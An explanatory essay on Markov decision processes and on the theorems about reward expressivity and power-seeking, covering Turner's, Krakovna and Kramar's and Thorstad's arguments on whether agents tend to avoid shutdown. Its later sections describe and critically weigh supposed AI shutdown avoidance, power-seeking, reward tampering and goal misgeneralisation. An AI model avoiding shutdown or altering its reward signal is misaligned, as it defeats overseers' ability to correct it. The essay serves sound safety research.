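# Markov decision processes in arguments about reward and power-seeking

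## What a Markov decision process is and how it is solved

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world and collects numerical rewards. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s, where a typical problem was deciding when to replace an ageing machine. They later became the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models, which is why so much theoretical argument about AI goals uses MDPs. A proof that most reward functions favour keeping options open, or that a slightly wrong reward can lead to very bad behaviour, is usually about an MDP, and its worth depends on the model's assumptions.

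An MDP has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount rate. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate these in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, stand still until people bring some, or, when the charge is low, drive home to recharge. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action. For example, a search that begins on a high charge leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α, while a search on a low charge may run the battery flat. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever someone has to rescue the robot. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied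 by γ^k.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery drained faster after a cold night, the state would have to include the temperature too. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a modeller can always meet this requirement by using the entire history as the state, but then no state ever occurs twice.

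In Murphy's account, discounting keeps the sum of all future reward finite even if the process never ends, provided γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Discounting also makes the agent favor early reward, and at γ = 0 only the present step counts. Murphy interprets γ as the chance of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.9 acts as if each step had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so it plans as if it will live for about ten steps.

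### Optimal value and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards the agent collects by starting there and following the policy. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy has in state s, and an optimal policy attains the optimal value in every state. Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has at least one optimal policy.

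Optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [R(s) + γ × expected V*(next state)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and the expectation averages over next states using the transition probabilities for action a. (Textbooks often let the reward depend on the action as well.) V* appears on both sides of the equation. There is one such equation for each state, and exactly one set of values satisfies them all. Given those values, choosing the action with the highest expected V* at the next state is an optimal policy.

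In a small example, the optimal policy changes with γ. The agent begins in "start", which has reward 0, and moves either to "candy", where it stays forever, or to "wait". From wait it moves to "chocolate" or "hug" and stays there. Candy gives reward 0.7 at every step, so at γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. Hug is worth 8 and is the better choice from wait. Wait gives reward 0.2, so its value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, and the optimal policy goes from start to wait. At γ = 0.5, it goes to candy instead.

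| State | Reward | Optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Optimal value, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 6.66 | 0.7 |
| candy | 0.7 | 7 | 1.4 |
| wait | 0.2 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| chocolate | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| hug | 0.8 | 8 | 1.6 |

The two routes tie when 0.7/(1 − γ) = 0.2 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ), which gives γ = 5/6. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, this corresponds to an expected life of six steps, and an agent that expects to last longer takes the route to the hug. The rewards are the same in both columns, so a reward function determines what is optimal only once the discount rate is fixed. Some of the power-seeking theorems hold only for γ near 1.

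### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeatedly improving a guess at the values. The first guess can be anything, such as zero for every state. Each sweep through the states replaces every value with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from the old values. This cuts the largest error in any state to at most γ times what it was.

To prove this, suppose the current guess is off by at most d in every state. The expected value of the next state is an average of these guesses, so it is also off by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces the error to at most γd. The reward term is exact and adds no error. Taking the maximum over actions adds none either, because if every candidate is off by at most γd, so is their maximum. The same reasoning shows that the equation has only one solution. If there were two, a sweep would have to bring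 them closer together, which is impossible because a sweep leaves every solution unchanged.

The factor γ also determines how many sweeps are needed. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 7 sweeps at γ = 0.5, 44 at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. But the decision can be correct long before the values are accurate. In the candy example at γ = 0.9, starting from zeros, candy ranks above wait for the first eight sweeps. The ninth puts wait ahead, 4.30 to 4.29, and the order never changes again, even though both values are still roughly 3 too low at that point.

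Ronald Howard published a different procedure, policy iteration, in 1960. It starts with a policy and computes its value, which is easier than finding V* because with the actions fixed, the Bellman equation has no maximum and becomes a set of linear equations. It then switches each state to the action that looks best one step ahead, and evaluates the new policy. Suppose the initial policy is to take the candy, and to choose chocolate if ever in wait. Under that policy, wait is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, so candy still looks best at the start, but hug is better than chocolate in wait. After that switch, the value of wait rises to 7.4, and the next round changes the action at the start as well. A further round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

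Policy iteration must eventually stop, as Sutton and Barto explain in *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of their textbook. Each round yields a strictly better policy unless the current one is already optimal, and a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies. It usually takes far fewer rounds than there are such policies. In their car-rental problem, a manager moves cars between two lots overnight. The problem has 441 states with up to 11 actions in each, and policy iteration reaches the optimum after four improvements.

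Both procedures need the full transition probabilities and rewards, and in their basic form both go through every state. Going through every state is infeasible for most problems of interest, because each variable in a state's description multiplies the number of states, and thirty yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion.

### From RAND to reinforcement learning

Richard Bellman began studying these problems at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In his autobiography, excerpted in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002), he recalls asking a colleague in the summer of 1949 what RAND was interested in, and the colleague suggested multistage decision processes. Bellman says he chose the name "dynamic programming" to hide his mathematical work from Secretary of Defense Wilson, who could not bear the word "research".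 He dates this to autumn 1950, but Wilson took office only in 1953, so he probably embellished the story.

The lasting idea was the policy, a rule for what to do in the current state. Comparing every possible sequence of decisions is impractical for all but the smallest problems, and Bellman argued in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) that a policy is all a decision-maker needs. In *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), he applied this idea to equipment replacement. A machine has several hidden sources of failure, and the state records how many items it has produced since each source was last examined. At every stage, the owner must decide whether to carry on, inspect parts or replace them, with the aim of minimizing expected cost.

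Bellman's 1957 paper has no discount rate. Bellman counted the stages remaining, N, and proved that the best total grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. The proof assumes that, whatever the decision, every state has at least some minimum chance of coming next. Bellman noted that weaker conditions would suffice, as long as the system does not split into disconnected parts. A choice the agent can never undo, like the candy, breaks that condition, and later arguments about power and shutdown concern such irreversible choices.

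The model took hold in machine learning three decades later. In his short memoir *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins describes flying home from a conference in 1987 with a paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson on learning to balance a pole, and wanting a theory to explain why their algorithm worked. He found one in his company's library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Dreyfus. Bellman and Dreyfus assumed the whole MDP was known. Watkins wondered what a small animal could learn if it lived inside an MDP and experienced it one state at a time. His answer was Q-learning, which he presented in his thesis of May 1989.

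Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what it is worth to take action a in state s and act optimally from then on. After each step the agent adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one. The update needs no transition probabilities because it uses the next state that actually occurred, and the average over many visits approximates the expectation in Bellman's equation. In the candy example, an agent that already values the state hug at 8 and steps there from the state wait moves its estimate for that step toward 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, which is the value that value iteration finds with full knowledge of the process.

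Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. The theorem requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. It also requires a look-up table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Large modern systems use neural networks instead, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Murphy notes that closely related updates can diverge with such networks.

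Sutton and Barto's textbook made this formalism standard in the field. They reduce any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour to three signals between an agent and its environment (actions, states and rewards). They justify the use of rewards with the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. They add that the framework may not represent every such problem usefully.

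### Language-model training as an MDP

Language-model training can also be described as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy is the network, which gives a probability to every possible next token. In the simplest set-up, the reward comes once, at the end of the response, and γ can be 1 because responses end. The reward can come from a preference model, a second network that learns from people's judgments of which of two answers is better, or from an automatic checker, which runs the program the language model wrote or compares its final answer with a known one.

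The state is the text so far, which contains the whole history, so the Markov property holds automatically. But there are too many states to sweep through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of a thousand tokens. Training instead adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens of better-scoring responses more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is not guaranteed to produce an optimal policy, and with the penalty it is not even designed to find the policy that is optimal for the reward alone. A theorem about optimal policies therefore needs some further argument before it applies to such a network.

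A language model is also harder to describe as a Markov decision process when it uses tools. When the model issues a command, a computer adds the output to the text, so the transition depends on a computer whose behaviour the training algorithm has no description of in advance. The text is also no longer the full state, because it leaves out the files on that computer and the user's intentions.

### Assumptions that later arguments lean on

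An agent in an MDP sees the whole state. If it sees only part of the state, like a robot in a maze that sees only the corridor ahead, the model is a partially observable MDP. The agent then has to act on a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The belief state restores the Markov property, but Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable", and most of the theorems about AI goals assume that the agent sees the whole state.

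The reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat its computation as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a convention for setting up the problem, and a real machine may be able to alter the sensor or file that its reward depends on.

The agent is also separate from its environment. Its policy, the function that picks its actions, is not part of any state, so no transition can damage or rewrite it. To model an agent that someone can switch off, the modeller has to add shutdown explicitly, for instance as a state that the agent can enter and never leave.

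## What a reward function can and cannot express

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximizing a scalar reward, a single number at each step. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal. If any set of acceptable policies counts, the hypothesis is false, and there is a counterexample with only two states and two actions. If a goal must be a preference about what happens, the hypothesis holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy five axioms.

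### Goals as sets or rankings of policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to get a learner, Bob, to do a task she has in mind. Alice can define the task by naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Her reward function must be Markov, meaning that the reward depends only on the latest step. The reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal from the start state and every other policy is worse. It expresses a ranking if the values of the policies, or the discounted rewards of the trajectories, follow the same order.

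For each kind of task, there are examples that no Markov reward can express. Suppose there are two states, the agent visits both, and Alice wants it to choose a different action in each. She accepts policy 12 (action 1 in the first state, action 2 in the second) and policy 21, but not 11 or 22. In an MDP, the agent's choice among optimal actions in one state does not affect which actions are optimal in the other. So if 12 and 21 are both optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, and 11 and 22 are optimal too.

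Abel and colleagues also try a more lenient test, in which acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. A reward function can pass this test if Alice wants action 1 in at least one state. Rewarding action 1 more than action 2 in both states puts 11 first, 12 and 21 behind it, and 22 last. No reward function can pass if she wants "different actions". Policy 12 would have to beat 11 and 22, the two policies that differ from it in a single state. A policy is optimal if no single-state change improves it, a fact that policy iteration relies on, so 12 would be the only optimal policy. By the same reasoning, 21 would also be the only optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

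Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that checks whether any reward function ranks a chosen set of acceptable policies above all others. With 20 states and 3 actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but the algorithm compares each acceptable policy only with those that differ from it in one state. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the expected discounted number of visits to the pair times its reward. Each comparison is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming finds the rewards that put the largest gap between acceptable and unacceptable policies. If the largest possible gap is zero, no suitable reward function exists. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, provided that rewards can be any real numbers.

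Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not much like the goals people have, so we can't infer from this how often a real designer would have a goal that no reward function can express. A more practical worry is that Alice may be able to express a task in each of several environments, yet have no single reward function that works in all of them.

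The "different actions" task fails because the state doesn't record what the agent did earlier. If Alice adds the first action to the state, she can give a reward of 1 for a second action that differs from it. Reward machines, which are small automata that track progress through a task, do this systematically. *FORM* (2025) describes a reward machine's state as an external memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office robot that receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing sub-tasks in the right order. Whether the robot should receive the 10 depends on where it has already been, which its position alone does not show.

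*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the "different actions" ranking can be expressed by both reward machines and linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach A". But linear temporal logic cannot express some rankings that Markov rewards can. Average reward per step also cannot express some rankings that Markov rewards can, because a long-run average ignores anything that happens only once. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, which oversimplifies if each can express something the other cannot.

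### Goals as preferences over histories

A ranking of policies can depend on what they would do in states the agent never reaches. In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the only acceptable policy takes action 1 in such a state, and no reward function can distinguish it from the otherwise identical policy that takes action 2 there.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because the world is partly random, the preferences also cover gambles over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onward, the gamble the first produces is always at least as good as the gamble the second produces.

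The first assumptions are the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Independence means that if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between those two is as good as the banana.

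Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these axioms if and only if it amounts to maximizing the expected value of some utility function u. We can already define a reward from u by setting the reward at each step to the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each one may depend on everything that came before, so this need not be a Markov reward.

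The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes the gap. If the same step t is added before two histories A and B, the axiom requires the difference between "t then A" and "t then B" to matter γ(t) times as much as the difference between A and B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues state this using only gambles. When γ(t) = 1, the agent must be indifferent between a 50/50 gamble on "t then A" and B and a 50/50 gamble on "t then B" and A.

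Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h, with higher expected u always meaning a better gamble. The main step of the proof is short. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom makes u(t then h) − γ(t)u(h) the same for every h. If h is the empty history, whose utility is 0, this quantity is just u(t), which becomes the reward r(t).

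The discount can vary from step to step; for instance, it can be 1 during a game and 0 at its end. Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives a similar formula from memorylessness, the axiom that the past never changes the agent's preferences among possible futures. This formula allows multipliers above 1, so a step can make the future matter more. A stronger axiom, additivity, gives the undiscounted sum of rewards.

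Bowling and colleagues use this framework to answer both counterexamples. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories, so a preference over histories cannot rank one above the other. The "different actions" task violates the fifth axiom. After action 1 the agent should prefer action 2, and after action 2 it should prefer action 1, but under the formula an earlier step cannot reverse the ranking of what follows.

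Wanting different actions is not irrational, though. The fifth axiom is better read as a condition on the state than on the goal. If the state includes the whole history, as it does in basic language-model training, any preference that satisfies the four older axioms has a suitable reward. Those four are more restrictive, because adding memory to the state does not produce a suitable reward for a preference that violates them.

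A reward that matches preferences over all histories is unique up to scale. If only the optimal policy matters, many different rewards work. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes which policies are optimal, for any function Φ of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for getting slower, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving.

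### Constraints, incomparable values and risk

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. Suppose a courier wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while spending at most $10 on fuel on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels for $10, and plan B delivers 8 for $14. The courier prefers A because B is over budget. But if a fair coin decides whether the courier follows the chosen plan or stays at home, B averages 4 parcels for $7 and A averages 2.5 parcels for $5. Both are now within budget, so the courier prefers B, which violates independence.

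The new preference also reverses if the coin sends the courier out, because plan B then costs $14 again and a courier who reapplies the rule switches to A. Bowling and colleagues find the same reversal in an environment with four histories, and show that constraints can also violate continuity. The best policy may even be random. Choosing B with probability 5/7 and otherwise staying at home costs exactly $10 on average and delivers an average of 5.7 parcels, more than plan A.

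Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep the independence axiom and drop only continuity. Their "safety first" axiom describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Such a goal needs two numbers, the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected reward if the agent avoids it. The reward matters only when the probabilities are tied. They prove that, under a condition like γ below 1, some deterministic policy is still optimal from every starting state, which is not guaranteed with constraints.

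However, this agent would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of a disaster by one in a trillion. Nearly every real action changes that chance slightly, so two actions would rarely tie on risk and the ordinary reward would hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that these goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable. They add that a scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment, for instance if it includes a large penalty for the disaster.

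Completeness causes a different problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points to the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays $100 more, while someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose after the raise. A reward function gives both options a number, so it always ranks them or ties them. An agent has to act even when its designer had no view about which option was better, but its reward function cannot represent that lack of a view.

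Attitudes to risk can violate independence or the fifth axiom, depending on their form. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a coin flip first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then picks another 0 or 1. The goal is to maximize the mean of the total minus λ times its variance.

| What the agent picks | Possible totals | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
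| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same as the coin | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Always picking 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and picking the opposite of the coin's result scores 1, so picking the opposite is best when λ is above 2. If the state doesn't include the result, the agent needs memory to pick the opposite, and no Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the result to the state. A reward of 1 for picking the opposite then produces the right behaviour.

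That solves the problem in this environment but not with the goal itself, because a variance penalty also violates independence. At λ = 3, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while a certain 0 scores 0. The agent therefore chooses the certain 0, even though the gamble could never leave it worse off. Since the agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, independence would require it to prefer the gamble to the certain 0.

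Other forms of caution satisfy all four older axioms. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, because the expected square root is 1 for the first and about 0.71 for the second. An extra unit adds less to the square root when the total is already large, so the state must include the running total. With that included, a Markov reward exists.

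Many people's choices violate independence, as in the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. In response to evidence of human irrationality, Bowling and colleagues distinguish how people behave from the goals they are pursuing. That is a fair reply if the choices are mistakes, but some people stand by them on reflection.

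### Is a scalar reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) claims that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward, which differs from Sutton's claim. Its best argument is that even a simple goal takes many skills in a complicated world. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen has to recognize dirt, handle fragile dishes and persuade people to make less mess. The expressivity theorems do not contradict this, because maximizing a reward can require intelligence even if the reward does not express what anyone wants.

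In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. This is true of weighted sums and the square-root agent, but not of variance penalties or constraints. Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is about safety. An agent that maximizes one number will accept a harm whenever a gain elsewhere outweighs it, and the designer has to decide in advance how much gain justifies how much harm. Giving each objective its own reward keeps this trade-off visible and makes it easier to change later.

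But an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing between actions. If the rule is a weighted sum, a scalar reward would produce the same behaviour, and the advantage of several rewards is being able to revise the weights. If the rule is a minimum level of safety on average, it has the courier's problem with budgets. So the case for several rewards is stronger as an argument about design than about what scalar rewards can express.

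Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, partly address this concern. They want agents to learn from measurable consequences, such as heart rate or exam results, instead of people's advance judgments of an action. But they concede that pursuing one such signal does not, on the surface, let users steer an AI toward whatever they want. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a scalar reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would adjust it. The agent still receives a single number, but that number is no longer a fixed function of the latest step. To treat it as a Markov reward, a modeller would have to include the user's goal and past feedback in the state.

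## The power-seeking theorems and what they show

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Nick Bostrom gave it roughly this form in 2012. Critics replied that it projects human instincts onto machines, and most of the argument on both sides was informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. How relevant this result is to real AI systems depends on what "most" means and on how training selects among possible goals.

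### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of a state, POWER, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is an average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a sum over the whole future into an average per step. Without it, the sum would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

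In the candy example, with the earlier rewards and γ = 0.9, the formula gives (0.1/0.9) × (7 − 0.7) = 0.7 at candy and (0.1/0.9) × (7.4 − 0.2) = 0.8 at wait. These values equal the most reward the agent can get per step from then on, which is the reward of candy in the first case and of hug in the second.

Now suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At candy, the agent can only get candy's reward, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. At wait, it can choose the larger of two rewards, chocolate's or hug's, which averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. Both figures hold for every γ between 0 and 1. From the start state, the agent can reach all three outcomes, so POWER there approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads to a state with more POWER. Waiting therefore seeks POWER compared with taking the candy.

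These numbers depend on the distribution. If candy were the only state that ever had a reward, candy would have more POWER than wait.

### Counting reward functions

To avoid relying on a guess about the distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They call the set of rearrangements an orbit. Suppose the three final outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and γ is so close to 1 that only the final outcome matters. There are six arrangements:

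| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | wait |

Four of the six arrangements favour waiting, and swapping rewards shows why. In any arrangement where candy is best, swapping candy's reward with chocolate's makes waiting best, and so does swapping it with hug's. These swaps all produce different arrangements, so at least twice as many arrangements favour waiting as favour candy. The argument works for any three different rewards.

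The main theorem covers γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step and one-off rewards don't count. Each policy produces a long-run pattern, the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another set with the states relabelled, and neither set shares states with the remaining useful patterns. Then, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is a weak sense of "most" because it allows ties, but Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the reverse claim is false.

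It follows that if there are several states where the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in another. Shutdown is usually one of these states, and the agent can't leave it, so an agent that does better elsewhere must never enter it. If the agent has a thousand such states to choose from and their rewards all differ, shutdown is best in at most one in a thousand of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a spot in the middle of a room, because a robot can pass through it on the way to somewhere better.

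Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man example in which a ghost is to the left. Going left leads only to "game over", while other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

Another theorem covers every γ, but it requires one action to offer a step-by-step copy of everything the other action offers. The candy example doesn't meet this condition because the agent reaches candy a step sooner than chocolate or hug. With random rewards and γ near 0, waiting is optimal only about half the time.

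Seeking POWER is also not always optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which a move to a state with POWER 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3, even though another move leads to a state with POWER 3/4. A simple layout produces these numbers. An agent can go to a bakery, where it may stay forever or walk on to a crossroads, or it can go straight to the crossroads, which leads to a beach and a forest. The bakery has more POWER because the agent can still reach three final outcomes from there. But with probability 2/3, the best outcome is the beach or the forest, which the agent reaches sooner by going straight to the crossroads.

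Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the whole state. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also point out that counting an orbit gives every arrangement equal weight, while designers try to choose good reward functions. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting arrangements can't establish it.

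### From optimal policies to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swap argument applies to any retargetable decision procedure, whether or not it is optimal. A decision procedure takes some parameters, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its parameters make it favour the first set, rearranging them makes it favour the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

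Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility avoids the ghost in four of them, and so does an agent that picks the lowest. A procedure that chooses at random gets fruit two-thirds of the time, whatever its parameters. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always runs into the ghost, because that procedure is not retargetable.

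Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. Suppose a procedure picks the first move with the highest immediate reward. For every arrangement in which it chooses "down", there are at least four in which it chooses one of the other four moves. For a trained network, however, the procedure is the whole training process, so the argument requires that changing the reward function changes what the finished network does. Rewards in this game are rare, and a training run that never finds a distant treasure won't produce a network that heads for it, however large the reward.

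Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. But developers could also use that flexibility to direct a system to accept shutdown, and a count of the possible settings doesn't show which ones they will choose.

Turner argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that a trained network need not pursue its reward at all. As Turner and Tadepalli summarize the point, reward in policy-gradient training changes the network's weights and so affects how it generalizes, but this doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike its training. A theorem about what maximizes the training reward may therefore not describe what the network is trying to do.

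Turner has since said that his original paper makes this mistake "super strongly", and he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He still likes the mathematics and thinks the retargetability paper has a better chance of applying to realistic systems. He now thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, though whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

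Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. They consider all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. A goal of getting the coin and a goal of reaching the end are both consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

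Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or go on to other states it has never seen. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal, and X is a state the agent can reach and keep returning to. If the discounted visits to X total more than one, shutdown must have a higher reward than X, because otherwise the agent would do better by going to X.

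If the rewards for shutdown and X are swapped, shutdown is no longer optimal, because the agent can collect the higher reward at X more than once. The new goal fits the training data just as well as the old one, since neither state appeared in training. If there are n states like X, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that avoid it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is nine. For the swap to make the agent avoid shutdown, its discounted visits to X must add up to more than one. If X takes three steps to reach and the agent can then stay there, the discount rate γ must be above about 0.62.

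The result rests on six assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from all the goals that fit the training data.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training.

The ban on negative rewards is important because, if every reward were negative, an agent that kept running would be penalized at every step, while one that shut down would be penalized only once. At a high discount rate, shutdown would then be optimal. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward forever, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is optimal.

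### Does the count predict anything?

The random choice of goal is harder to defend. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, imagines coming across someone's unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you walk away, because you have already learned not to steal or hurt animals. Trained networks also learn general features, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Swapping rewards between unseen states ignores any similarity between those states.

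The CoinRun result supports Thorstad. The agent learned the wrong goal, but it was a simple one that had worked in training, not a random assignment of values to unfamiliar states. That kind of failure could still be dangerous. To predict it, we would need to know which features the network had learned, and the n/(n + 1) calculation doesn't use that information.

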